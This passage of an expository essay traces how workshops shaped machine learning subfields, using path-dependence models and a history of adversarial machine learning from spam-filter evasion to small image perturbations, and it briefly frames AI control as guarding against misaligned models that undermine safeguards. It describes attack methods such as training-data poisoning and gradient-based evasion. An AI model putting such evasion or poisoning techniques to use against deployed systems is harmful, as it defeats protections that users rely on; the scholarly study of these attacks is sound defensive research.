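# How Dedicated Workshops and Conferences Shape New Research Subfields: Machine Learning Fairness, Adversarial Robustness and AI Control

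## What a venue does for a young field, and what lock-in would mean

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data. A new line of research in it usually begins with a few papers by people who hardly know one another. If the topic attracts more researchers, some of them organise a workshop, which occasionally grows into a conference. Consolidation is the process by which these scattered researchers come to share a name, a set of problems and a place to meet. Its most visible product is a dedicated venue, a recurring workshop or conference devoted to one subfield.

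Three subfields have gone through this at different times. Adversarial robustness is the study of models that must stay correct when somebody tampers with their inputs, and its researchers were meeting at security workshops in the 2000s. Machine learning fairness, the study of how models treat different social groups, got its workshops in the middle of the 2010s. AI control, the youngest, dates from 2023 and concerns safeguards meant to hold even if an AI model is misaligned (has aims its developers did not intend) and tries to undermine them. In each case the early meetings may have fixed how researchers posed the problem, which tests they shared and who had prestige. Or the meetings may have changed little, because datasets, money and outside events were already pushing the field in the same direction. Whether the meetings made a difference matters to people now founding them in newer parts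 of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

### How computer scientists publish

Peer-reviewed conferences are the primary place of publication in computer science, according to *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*, advice to universities that Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Computing Research Association, which represents computing departments and laboratories in North America. In most other sciences, a paper counts once a journal has published it, and a conference talk mainly advertises it. Acceptance rates at computing conferences can be below 20%, and a conference paper ranks level with a journal article or above it. An earlier memo from the association, *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, already told committees that the field prefers conference publication and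 that counting journal articles misses much of a candidate's work. Departments act on this advice. Swarthmore College's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*, for example, call conferences the typical premier venue, and the department sends the association's document to the college's tenure committee to explain this.

Three general conferences dominate machine learning: NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Workshops usually run alongside them for a day or so. The organisers choose a topic, invite speakers and review short submissions lightly. Most workshop papers are not archival, meaning they do not count as formal publications and the same work can be published elsewhere. An author can therefore present a half-finished idea at a workshop, collect objections,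 and submit the finished paper to a main conference some months later. A workshop needs only a room and a slot in the host conference's programme, so a topic can have one long before it could support its own conference. The workshop also identifies people who know the topic, whom the larger conference can ask to review papers on it.

Researchers build careers in the field on accepted papers and, above those, on spotlight and oral presentations, awards and invited keynotes, all of which are noisy measures of quality. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS gave a sample of its submissions to two independent committees. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) recount in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* that both times the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. The committees agreed even less about the top papers. In 2021 each chose between 25 and 29 of the shared papers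 for a spotlight or an oral, and only 3 papers were on both lists. Yet past acceptances are becoming a condition of entry. Under ICLR's rules for 2027, an author who has never published at a major venue may submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. In a simulation calibrated to the NeurIPS results, Arbuzov and colleagues found that after three rounds, authors with a past acceptance exceeded the rest in average ability by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The size of that gap depends on their modelling assumptions, but such a rule clearly gives authors who were lucky one year an advantage the next.

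Growth has made selection harder. NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026, and ICML received 26,600 valid submissions in 2026, according to *Rejoinder* (2026), an article on peer review at ICML. *Position* (2025), a paper on the strain on AI conferences, finds that AI publications grew nearly exponentially over a decade while theory and systems stayed fairly stable. Nobody can read programmes of this size. A dedicated venue picks out a few dozen papers that people in the subfield can read and argue about, which is probably worth more to a young topic in 2026 than it was in 2006. But programme committees have less influence where the leading work comes from companies, because frontier laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek release much of their work as reports without waiting for peer review (*Rejoinder*, 2026).

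### Meetings that configure a field

Management scholars have a name for gatherings of this kind. Lampel and Meyer (2008), in *Field-Configuring Events as Structuring Mechanisms*, define field-configuring events as temporary social organisations, such as trade shows, professional gatherings and technology contests, that "encapsulate and shape the development of professions, technologies, markets, and industries". They give six defining characteristics:

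- The event assembles people from different professions, organisations and places in one location.
- It lasts from a few hours to a few days.
- It leaves unstructured time for people to meet face to face.
- It includes ceremony and staged performance.
- Participants exchange information and work out together what it means.
- Participants gain contacts and reputation that they can use elsewhere.

A one-day workshop with a poster session, a coffee break and a best-paper prize meets all six criteria. None of them requires an effect on the field, so calling a meeting field-configuring is not evidence that it changed the field. Schüßler, Grabher and Müller-Seitz (2015), in *Field-configuring events*, report a common complaint that the concept lacks focus and therefore explains little. They also observe that researchers have favoured conspicuous events such as the Olympic Games and the Grammy awards.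 Studying mostly such events will tend to make events in general look powerful.

Lampel and Meyer's distinction between strong and weak field mandates is more useful for comparing cases. An event has a strong mandate when the main actors in a field grant it formal authority over some matter, or when it comes close to a monopoly on legitimacy. Their examples are the annual meetings of the American Bar Association and the DARPA Grand Challenge, the US government's contest for self-driving vehicles. An event with a weak mandate is mostly a hub where people meet, form overlapping circles and plan projects, and any influence it has comes through those circles. The history of the cochlear implant, studied by Raghu Garud, includes both kinds of meeting. Supporters of single-electrode and multi-electrode devices fought bitterly at professional meetings in 1985 and 1987. The dispute ended at a third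 conference, which the US National Institutes of Health had convened to set a standard. A typical machine learning workshop starts with a fairly weak mandate, which grows stronger if the workshop becomes archival and hiring committees begin to count its papers.

According to Lampel and Meyer, the role of events also changes as a field ages. While a field is emerging, its meetings set standards, define practices, codify vocabulary and position the field in relation to its neighbours. Once it has matured, its meetings mostly replicate it by refining and solidifying existing beliefs, guarding boundaries, and holding ceremonies that confirm the dominant norms. If so, new terms and tests should cluster around the first few meetings, and later programmes should largely repeat them. Established events can still change, however. Conflict with local groups led to fundamental changes at the Annecy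 animation festival in France, a case in the collection that Schüßler and colleagues edited.

Two caveats from Lampel and Meyer apply to workshops. The first is that organisers often fail to get what they wanted. In the late 1990s Rob Stuart, a fellow at the Rockefeller Family Fund, set out to turn a loose network of technology advisers to charities into a recognised field. After a series of planning meetings, he meant to launch a national strategy at a three-day conference at Kykuit, New York, but the foundation officers there instead backed NPower, an organisation tied to Microsoft. The second caveat is that events are products of a field as well as drivers of it, since somebody has to find a topic promising before anyone organises an event on it. A workshop that appears just before a surge of papers may have caused the surge, or its organisers may have seen the surge coming.

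### Path dependence, with a worked example

If a first meeting tips a field toward one way of posing its problem, whether this still matters ten years later depends on what happens in between. Economists study such lasting effects as path dependence. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, calls a sequence of changes path-dependent if events far in the past, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. David's example is the QWERTY keyboard layout, which grew out of attempts to stop the typebars of one early typewriter from jamming. Later machines did not have this problem, but by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY anyway.

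David attributes this to three conditions, each of which has a counterpart in research. *Technical interrelatedness* meant that a keyboard was worth more if typists had trained on it. A benchmark, which is a shared dataset or test environment with a score, is worth more when there is code written for it and earlier scores to compare against. *Economies of scale* meant that the system became cheaper to use as it spread. Similarly, each published score makes the next comparison easier. *Quasi-irreversibility of investment* meant that typists could not easily retrain, and a doctoral student who has spent two years mastering one formulation of a problem also finds it hard to switch. Railways show the same pattern. New lines nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers preferred another, according to *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history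 site EH.net.

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, illustrates these consequences with an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone joins it, and small inducements will not get them to switch. Nobody could have predicted the winning side from the drivers' preferences. Minor accidents early on may have decided it, so its win doesn't show that it was better.

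Suppose a new subfield has two framings of its problem, A and B, with one paper each, and each new author adds one paper, picking a framing with probability equal to its current share of the papers. This is a Pólya urn, in which one draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The chance that the first three new authors all pick A is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. The chance that they all pick B is the same, so half of such subfields would start with three new papers in a row on the same framing, even though neither framing has an advantage.

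After three picks of A, the count is 4 to 1 and A's share is 80%. With probability 4/5 the next author picks A and the share rises to 5/6; with probability 1/5 the next author picks B and it falls to 4/6. The expected share is (4/5 × 5/6) + (1/5 × 4/6) = 24/30, which is still 80%. The expected share stays the same at every later step, whatever the counts, so A's expected long-run share is also 80%. The proof is in *Basic models and questions in statistical network analysis* (2016). Three chance picks have therefore raised A's expected long-run share from 50% to 80%. If each framing had already had 50 papers, the same three picks would have raised it only to 53/103, or 51.5%.

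A's expected share is 80%, but the share settles at a different value in each run of the process. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) shows that every final share is equally likely from the original start of one paper each. From a start of 4 to 1, the general theorem in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* implies that A's final share x follows a beta distribution with density 4x³. A therefore finishes above 90% about a third of the time, and B finishes with the majority 1 time in 16. Under a proportional pull, early chance differences have a lasting effect, but the minority framing keeps some share of the papers.

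The outcome changes when the leading framing's pull grows faster than its share of papers. Suppose a paper gets published only if its reviewer works within the same framing as its author, and reviewers, like authors, come from the two framings in proportion to their papers. If A has four papers for every one of B's, author and reviewer both work within A with probability 16/25 and both within B with probability 1/25. The odds among published papers are therefore 16 to 1, so each framing's pull grows as the square of its number of papers. Oliveira (2018), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, treats the general case, where a framing with n papers has a pull of n^p for some power p.

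| Pull of a framing with n papers | Chance that the next paper uses A, at 4 to 1 | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of n (p = 1/2) | 67% | The shares even out and the early lead disappears |
| n (p = 1) | 80% | The shares settle at a random split |
| n squared (p = 2) | 94% | From some point on, one framing gets every new paper |

For any power above 1, one framing is certain to eventually receive every new paper. If the power is 2 and framing A leads B by 4 papers to 1, the chance that B never receives another paper is about 76%. Oliveira also shows that a clear leader can take a long time to emerge and is then very hard to displace. In a large field, a framing with 52% of the papers will almost surely never drop to 51%. So the outcome may be decided well after the first workshop.

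The reviewer example may also explain why people with an outvoted framing start their own meetings. A separate venue gives them separate reviewers, so the squaring no longer puts them at a disadvantage. It can still disadvantage whichever framings are in the minority at the new venue.

The urn model leaves out differences in quality between the two framings, the possibility of a third, and the effects of funders and scandals. Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, adds that the order of events does not matter in the Pólya urn. Three picks of A followed by one of B leave the same urn as one of B followed by three of A. If being first matters in itself, the reason must be something the urn lacks, such as routines and social ties that build up around an early choice. Page also describes an urn in which drawing one colour adds a ball of the other, so the mix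 always returns to an even split. Research behaves partly like this, since reviewers tire of a crowded topic. Page warns that each step can depend on the one before even when the long-run outcome does not depend on history, and that historians can often document only the step-by-step dependence. For example, records showing that a 2016 paper took its definition from a 2014 workshop would not establish whether the field would have arrived at the same definition anyway.

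### Lock-in, merit and common cause

If a benchmark that appeared at a subfield's first workshop still dominates the subfield's papers a decade later, the reason may be lock-in, meaning that researchers know of something better but stay with the benchmark because switching has become hard. They may also keep it because it is good. Or a common cause, such as a large dataset release or a new grant programme, may have produced both the workshop and the benchmark's popularity, in which case the workshop did not cause the benchmark to persist.

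Telling lock-in from merit is hard, as the dispute over the QWERTY keyboard shows. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, dispute David's account of QWERTY and separate three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists and does no harm. In the second, it turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time. In the third, people had a feasible way to recognise and reach a better outcome but did not take it. They argue that most historical examples establish only one of the first two degrees but are presented as if they showed the third. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and finds that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs, which would make the textbook case of lock-in a case of merit. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the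 Quest for Historical Economics*, rejected the three-degree scheme as of limited use for studying history and misleading for policy.

The scheme is still useful for judging a research field, because applying it requires asking what people knew and when. If a benchmark looked sensible in its first year and poor in its tenth, the people who adopted it did not necessarily make a mistake. A case for lock-in also needs published criticism that the field's own members accept, an available alternative, and continued use of the old benchmark for reasons such as comparability with earlier papers or reviewers' expectations. The case would be stronger if researchers switched quickly once somebody made switching easier, for instance by rerunning all the old methods on a new dataset. All this would still not prove that switching had been worthwhile, since the effort of coordinating everyone, which Liebowitz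 and Margolis count against switching, sometimes exceeds the gain.

When a benchmark persists on merit rather than through lock-in, newcomers with nothing invested in it choose it too. So do outsiders, such as engineers who have to make a product work and do not care what reviewers expect. Its use also falls when someone demonstrates a flaw in it.

Evidence for a common cause comes mainly from timing and comparisons. If the framing was already spreading before the first meeting, or spread equally fast among authors who never attended, the meeting probably did little. Good comparisons include topics that were affected by the same outside shock but got no workshop, and natural experiments such as the accidental cancellation of a conference. A common cause would explain where an agenda came from, while lock-in or merit would explain why it stayed, so more than one explanation can be true. For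 example, a funder may have started both a workshop and its agenda, and researchers may then have become stuck with the agenda.

### What to observe

We can compare the histories of the three subfields by their problem framing, benchmarks and status hierarchy. Meetings leave good records of these features. Lampel and Meyer list printed programmes, attendee rosters, sponsors, talks and what an observer can learn in the corridors.

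Problem framing is the agreed statement of what the problem is, including what researchers assume and what would count as solving it. It appears explicitly in calls for papers and in the definitions at the start of technical papers. A study of a venue's influence should compare the first call for papers with papers from five or ten years later. It should also compare the call with earlier papers, since a definition already in use cannot have come from the meeting. In security-minded subfields, much of the framing is in the threat model, a statement of what an adversary wants, knows and can do.

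Benchmarks are the easiest to count. A researcher can record who introduced a dataset, whether a meeting adopted it or ran a contest on it, and what fraction of papers report results on it each year. Stated reasons for using a dataset matter as much as the counts, because both lock-in and merit would lead to heavy use.

A field's status hierarchy is its ranking of people and institutions, visible in who organises, who speaks, who wins awards and who gets cited. *Medical and scientific conferences as sites of sociological interest* (González-Santos and Dimond, 2015) reviews a tradition that treats these as more than formalities. The anthropologist Larissa Lomnitz interpreted chairing sessions and giving prizes as rites. Thomas Söderqvist and Arthur Silverstein described conferences as places where scientists negotiate which topics are interesting and distribute rank. They used attendee lists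 from immunology meetings between 1951 and 1972 to map how that discipline formed. For a young subfield, the telling measure is turnover, which can be judged by counting how many of the fifth year's organisers and invited speakers were already there in the first. Low turnover does not by itself show that the meeting gave these people their standing, since organisers tend to invite people who are already well known.

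Recollections are weaker evidence than any of these records. González-Santos and Dimond review Pnina Abir-Am's study of a 1984 conference that marked fifty years since the first X-ray photograph of a protein. The speakers celebrated the photograph as the beginning of molecular biology, although its 1934 announcement in *Nature* was brief.

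## Adversarial learning in the security workshops, 2004 to 2013

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the start of research on adversarial robustness to 2004, with work on spam filters. Many papers date it instead to 2014, when researchers were learning that changes too small to see could make deep neural networks misread images, and *Wild Patterns* calls this a misconception. Biggio and Roli both took part in the work before 2014, at the University of Cagliari, so they have an interest in the earlier date, but the papers and meetings they cite are on record. Chan and Lippmann (2006) also mention workshops on machine learning for computer security in 2003 and 2004. That topic then mostly meant using learning to detect attacks, and the concern that attackers would adapt to the learning was newer.

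### Spam filtering as a game

Machine learning usually assumes that the data a program receives after training resemble the data it trained on. Spammers break this assumption on purpose by misspelling suspicious words or inserting innocent ones once a filter starts to catch their messages. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled this contest as a game between Classifier and Adversary. Classifier gains or loses utility according to how it labels each message, and measuring a message's features can also reduce its utility. Adversary can alter spam but not legitimate mail. It loses utility with each alteration and gains utility when spam gets through.

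Their filter was a naive Bayes classifier. It gives each word a weight, the logarithm of how many times more likely the word is in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocks a message if the weights add up to more than a threshold. Adversary looks for the set of changes that brings the total below the threshold at the lowest cost. Suppose a message is 3 points over. Misspelling one word removes 2 points and costs 1 unit, adding an innocent word removes 1.5 points and also costs 1 unit, and rewriting the whole sales pitch removes 4 points and costs 5 units. The first two changes together remove 3.5 points for 2 units, which is the lowest cost that works. Adversary makes them if getting the message through is worth more than 2 units, and otherwise leaves the message alone. The attacker's own interests limit the tampering, since a spammer gains nothing from a message too garbled to sell the product.

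Dalvi and colleagues then worked out Classifier's best reply to this strategy. In their spam experiments, a filter that anticipated the camouflage could greatly outperform a standard one. They proved that an equilibrium exists and can be found efficiently when every change either carries a penalty of one unit or is impossible. With other penalties the calculation is generally intractable, so they mostly studied a single move by each player. They also assumed that each player knows everything about the other. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), objected that no real attacker has perfect knowledge of the filter, and studied how an attacker could learn enough about it by sending test messages. Rubinstein, Huang and colleagues later listed open problems in this version of the task, in which the attacker has to use few queries to find a message that passes with a low penalty.

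### A taxonomy of attacks

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, asked what kinds of attack were possible at all. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, presented a first classification at a security conference in Taipei, with network intrusion detection as the main example. The fuller version is in *The security of machine learning* (2010), by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, who applied it to spam. They classify attacks along three axes:

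- *Influence.* A causative attack alters the data on which the system trains. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits mistakes that the trained system already makes.
- *Security violation.* An integrity attack gets something harmful past the system. An availability attack makes the system block so much harmless material that people can no longer use it.
- *Specificity.* A targeted attack concerns one particular input, and an indiscriminate attack any input from a broad class.

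Each axis has two options, which makes eight classes. The table below covers all eight with four attacks on a spam filter, because each attack has a targeted and an indiscriminate variant.

| | Integrity: spam gets in | Availability: legitimate mail is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Send harmless messages that teach the filter to accept a later spam | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block normal mail |
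| Exploratory | Disguise the spam by misspelling words or using synonyms | Forge the victim's address as the sender of a spam campaign, so that bounces and angry replies flood the inbox |

Barreno and colleagues illustrate the top-left cell with a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" to users whose filter retrains regularly on incoming mail. Before the campaign, the spammer sends a harmless message with exactly the same words, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that registers only which words occur cannot tell the two apart, so once it has learned that the harmless message is legitimate, it lets the advertisement through too. The attack fails if the filter doesn't retrain in time, and it is harder with words such as "Viagra" that strongly indicate spam. The attack is targeted if the spammer needs this particular pitch to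 arrive, and indiscriminate if any of a hundred variants would do.

The taxonomy also determines the costs to each side. Attacker and defender each have a cost function, which assigns a cost to every possible labelling of every message. In the watch example, the defender's cost is high when the filter labels the advertisement as legitimate. In an availability attack, the cost would be high for blocked legitimate mail instead, and in an indiscriminate attack, the high costs would be spread over many messages. In the game, the defender first chooses a learning method, and the attacker then chooses how to manipulate the training data and the later messages. The filter is then trained, and both sides add up their costs. In an exploratory attack, the attacker controls only the later messages. Barreno and colleagues warned that making a method more robust to the worst case generally makes it less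 effective on average, a trade-off that also arose in later work on images.

### Three meetings and their agendas

By 2007 the subfield had a formal model and a first taxonomy, but researchers on spam, malware and intrusion detection still worked largely separately. That December, Pavel Laskov, of the Fraunhofer institute FIRST and the University of Tübingen, and Richard Lippmann, of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, organised a workshop at the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) called *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*. They wanted to find out whether the different security applications shared problems and solutions, and whether machine learning could work against an adversary at all. They also wanted to interest the NIPS community in computer security. A month later Laskov (2008) circulated a call for papers for a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, with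 questions about how much effort an attacker needs to evade a system and what trade-offs there might be between accuracy and robustness. The fuller Berkeley taxonomy appeared in that issue.

AISec, the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security, first met in October 2008 alongside the Conference on Computer and Communications Security, a leading conference run by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). It published archival proceedings from the start, and Dirk Balfanz and Jessica Staddon edited the first volume. The nine papers in the first programme, listed by dblp (2008), covered a broad range of topics, including puzzles for telling humans from machines, privacy settings, online reputation and computer worms. Only one title concerned attacks on learning itself, a position paper on open problems by Barreno, Bartlett and colleagues (2008). The welcome to the second meeting,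 in ACM's proceedings (2009), gives the mission as more collaboration between the security and AI communities, an aim that hardly defines a research problem.

AISec helped name the subfield. Doug Tygar of Berkeley gave a keynote there in 2010, which became an invited paper in the 2011 proceedings. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, defined an emerging field of that name as the study of learning techniques that work against an adversarial opponent. The NIPS organisers had already used the phrase in 2007.

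The third meeting took place in September 2012 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts week-long seminars in computer science. According to Schloss Dagstuhl's page on *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (2012), Laskov and Tygar organised it with Anthony Joseph of Berkeley and Fabio Roli of Cagliari. Of the 29 participants, three worked at technology companies, one worked at Germany's federal office for information security, and nearly all the others came from universities. The participants discussed how to represent an adversary properly in a learning method and how to overcome security practitioners' reluctance to trust machine learning. They also asked for benchmarks to measure how secure an algorithm is. In the manifesto that followed, Joseph, Laskov and colleagues (2013) gave priority to methods with provable security guarantees. They mentioned computer vision only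 in a list of possible further applications, mainly because of biometrics such as face recognition.

The same people appear throughout. Lippmann attended the Dagstuhl meeting that Laskov co-organised. Benjamin Rubinstein co-wrote the 2008 position paper and the paper that came out of Tygar's keynote, and he was an editor of the proceedings that published the keynote paper. This is a status hierarchy with little turnover, though the field was so small that there were few other people to ask. The meetings gave the framing a wider audience within security and, through the special issue, a place in a machine learning journal. They did not originate it, because both the game and the first taxonomy predate the NIPS workshop.

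### Attacks that follow the gradient

By the early 2010s researchers knew that linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, were easy to evade, and some hoped that nonlinear ones would be safer. As Biggio and Roli recount, Nedim Šrndić and Laskov built a nonlinear detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it in the most aggressive way they could think of. Only 0.025% of the malicious files got through. Šrndić and Laskov had no rigorous explanation, but suspected that the nonlinearity hid the important features from the attacker.

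The suspicion was wrong, as Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, demonstrated with Šrndić and Laskov among the co-authors. The earlier attack had been suited to linear classifiers. The new one used the gradient of the classifier's score, which gives the direction in which the score changes fastest as the features change. If g(x) is the score of a file with features x, and a positive score means malware, the attacker solves

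minimise g(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max,

where x′ is the altered file, d measures how much has changed and d_max is the most the attacker can change. The attacker takes a small step that lowers the score, checks that the result is still allowed, and repeats. For malware the rules of the application matter as well. Deleting code might break the file, so the attacker could only add features.

This method evaded nonlinear support vector machines (a standard type of classifier) and neural networks, even without full knowledge of the target. An attacker could collect similar data, train a substitute classifier on it, and craft files that fooled the substitute and usually the target too. Šrndić and Laskov later used the attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

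Biggio and colleagues included an example with images, and *AdversariaLib* (2016), which describes the group's software library, reproduces it. A program alters a handwritten 3 until a classifier labels it a 7, then keeps altering it so that the classifier becomes more confident in its mistake. Continuing past the first error makes sense in security, because an attacker who can alter the input by a certain amount will use the full amount. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against that amount. Searching for the smallest change that causes an error became popular with the work on deep networks. They regard that search as a test of sensitivity and a poor test of security.

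### Why the later wave passed this work by

Deep learning researchers later rediscovered much of this. Biggio and Roli list substitute classifiers and iterative gradient attacks among the ideas that reappeared independently. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) agrees that the new work on defences mostly developed without close connections to the older field. It cites Biggio and Roli for this, so it is not independent evidence, but its co-author Ian Goodfellow was a leading researcher in the newer work and had no obvious reason to concede the point. The paper also criticises defence papers for studying toy games, but exempts several of the older studies of spam, malware and intrusion detection. Nicholas Carlini, known for breaking many of the new defences, has admitted to missing prior work. Biggio, Carlini and colleagues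 (2022) brought machine learning and security researchers together at another Dagstuhl seminar.

Distance between disciplines may partly explain why the older work was overlooked. The older community mostly met at security events, while the discoverers of adversarial images were trying to understand what deep networks had learned. Because these researchers had no attacker in mind, they had little reason to search the security literature. But the 2007 workshop was held at NIPS to reach machine learning researchers, and the taxonomy appeared in a machine learning journal. Biggio and Roli also find the 2014 start date in computer security papers, which distance between disciplines cannot explain.

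The community's small size is a better explanation. From 2008 to 2013 AISec received 118 submissions and accepted 59, according to ACM's figures and, for 2011, the foreword to that year's proceedings (Rubinstein, 2011). Many of these papers had nothing to do with attacks on learning. By contrast, Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on adversarial examples and defences posted online in about two years. Few of the people writing or reviewing those papers can have attended the earlier meetings. The community was also marginal within security, where Rieck (2011) found few practical results from machine learning and notable scepticism about it. Still, the older framing had dozens of papers, which would have put it far ahead at the start in the urn model, where new authors choose a framing in proportion to the papers already using it. But the model assumes that new authors see all the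 existing papers, and here they apparently did not.

AISec survived and broadened its scope, but its early framing did not become the standard one. The workshop had 72 submissions in 2024, according to ACM's proceedings for that year. The call for papers for its 19th edition (2026) still lists spam and malware, now alongside deceptive alignment and the containment of autonomous agents.

The lack of an easy shared test probably mattered too. A realistic attack on a PDF detector has to leave the file working, and a realistic spam email has to advertise something, so results from one application are a poor guide to another. Intrusion detection had a common dataset, from an evaluation by the US defence research agency DARPA and Lincoln Laboratory, but a 2003 study cited by Barreno and colleagues found that detectors could distinguish its attacks from normal traffic by accidental features of the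 data. Participants at Dagstuhl were still asking for benchmarks in 2012.

This is a better explanation for why newcomers did not adopt the older tests than for why they did not cite the older papers, since anyone can read a taxonomy without running an experiment. A simple test was also possible. The altered 3 came from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits that machine learning researchers already used widely. Biggio and colleagues had the images and a limit on how far an attacker could change them, but they used the digits as an illustration and malware as the real test.

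## How small image perturbations became the standard problem, 2013 to 2018

Biggio and colleagues published their gradient attack on malware detectors in 2013. That December, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, a group from Google, New York University and elsewhere, reported a similar weakness in deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They wanted to know what image classifiers had learned. Part of their paper is about whether single units inside a network stand for recognisable features. The rest is about stability, or whether a network that labels a photograph correctly gives the same label to any almost identical photograph, as it seemed natural to expect.

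To test this, they took a picture x and a wrong label l and looked for the smallest change r that would produce that label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l,

where f gives the network's label, ‖r‖₂ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, and every pixel value has to stay between 0 and 1. The exact minimum is hard to find, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. This worked on every picture they tried. For AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, the average distortion was about 0.0065, which is less than two steps on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. They got AlexNet to label a whole series of different pictures "ostrich", although a person could hardly tell the altered pictures from the originals. Random noise did far less harm. Noise strong enough to make handwritten digits barely readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while computed changes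 of about a sixteenth of that size brought accuracy to zero. Many of the changes computed for one network also fooled others, including networks trained on different pictures.

Gilmer and colleagues later pointed out that the work had no security motivation. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group had expected that changing the label would require visible changes to the object or its background, which would have revealed what the network relied on. The experiments involved no opponent, although the term "adversarial examples" implied one. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a 2018 keynote summary, co-author Ian Goodfellow recalls coining the term while helping to write the paper.

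In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced the search for the smallest change with a fixed limit on how far each pixel value could move. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. Suppose a linear classifier adds up n pixel values with weights of average size m. If an attacker moves every value by ε in the more damaging direction, the total changes by εmn. For a small colour picture with 3,072 values and an ε of 8/255, the change is about 96m. This equals the effect of moving 96 values of average weight across the full scale, although each value has moved by only about 3% of it.

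This reasoning led to the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs very little computation. It computes the gradient of the network's error once and moves every value by ε in whichever direction increases the error. Goodfellow and colleagues justified the limit by the precision of digital images. A file with 8 bits per value discards anything finer than 1/255, so a classifier should not react to smaller changes. Their own experiments soon went beyond this argument. On the MNIST digits they used an ε of 0.25, a quarter of the whole scale, because each pixel essentially records ink or no ink and people can still read the result. At that setting the attack fooled one network 89.4% of the time, and 17.9% after they had trained the network on such examples.

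### The problem in formal terms

The small-perturbation problem is the task of keeping a classifier correct when every input may be changed by at most a fixed small amount. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a contest between a trainer and an attacker. With a limit of ε on the size of the change, it reads

minimise over θ the average, over pictures x with correct labels y, of max L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

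θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts, δ is the change to the picture, and L is the loss, a penalty that grows as the network's answer gets worse. For each picture, the attacker picks the allowed change with the highest loss. The trainer then adjusts θ to minimize the average of these highest losses. Because this is an average, a network can score well while some pictures remain easy to attack. The limit on δ resembles the one in the attack by Biggio and colleagues, but this problem has nothing like their extra rules for malware.

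The size of a change depends on the norm, a way of reducing many small differences to one number. The usual formula is ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), where δᵢ is the change to the i-th value. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three versions researchers used. The L2 norm (p = 2) is ordinary straight-line distance, which stays small if many values each move a little. As p grows, the largest change increasingly dominates the sum, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An attacker with an L∞ limit may alter the whole picture as long as no value moves far. The L0 norm counts how many pixels differ, regardless of how much.

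Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values. Under an L∞ limit of 8/255, each value can move by at most 8 steps, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. That gives up to 17 whole-number settings per value and up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted pictures, too many to check individually. If every value moves by the full 8 steps, the L2 length of the change is √3072 × 8, or about 443.

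A picture might have a dark left half, with all values at 20, and a bright right half, with all values at 200. If it is shifted one pixel to the right and the empty column on the left is filled with dark pixels, a viewer sees the same picture. But one column of 32 pixels has turned from bright to dark, so 96 values have each changed by 180, which is more than 22 times the limit. The L2 length of the change is √96 × 180, or about 1,764, roughly four times the largest that the L∞ limit allows. The shift is small only in the L0 norm, since 32 of 1,024 pixels have changed. In a photograph with any texture, nearly all of them would change.

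*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) measured the whole CIFAR-10 test set before and after scaling, rotating and shifting, and found that none of the altered pictures stayed within the usual limits on perturbation size. Small rotations and shifts alone can sharply reduce a network's accuracy, according to *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), whose code came from Mądry's laboratory. A change with a small norm can still remove an important edge and alter what a person sees, as *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out.

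The norms still became standard. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with over 100 citations, measured attacks with norms on pixel values. Based on its own tests with human viewers, the paper advised against using these norms to define a small change.

### How the framing spread

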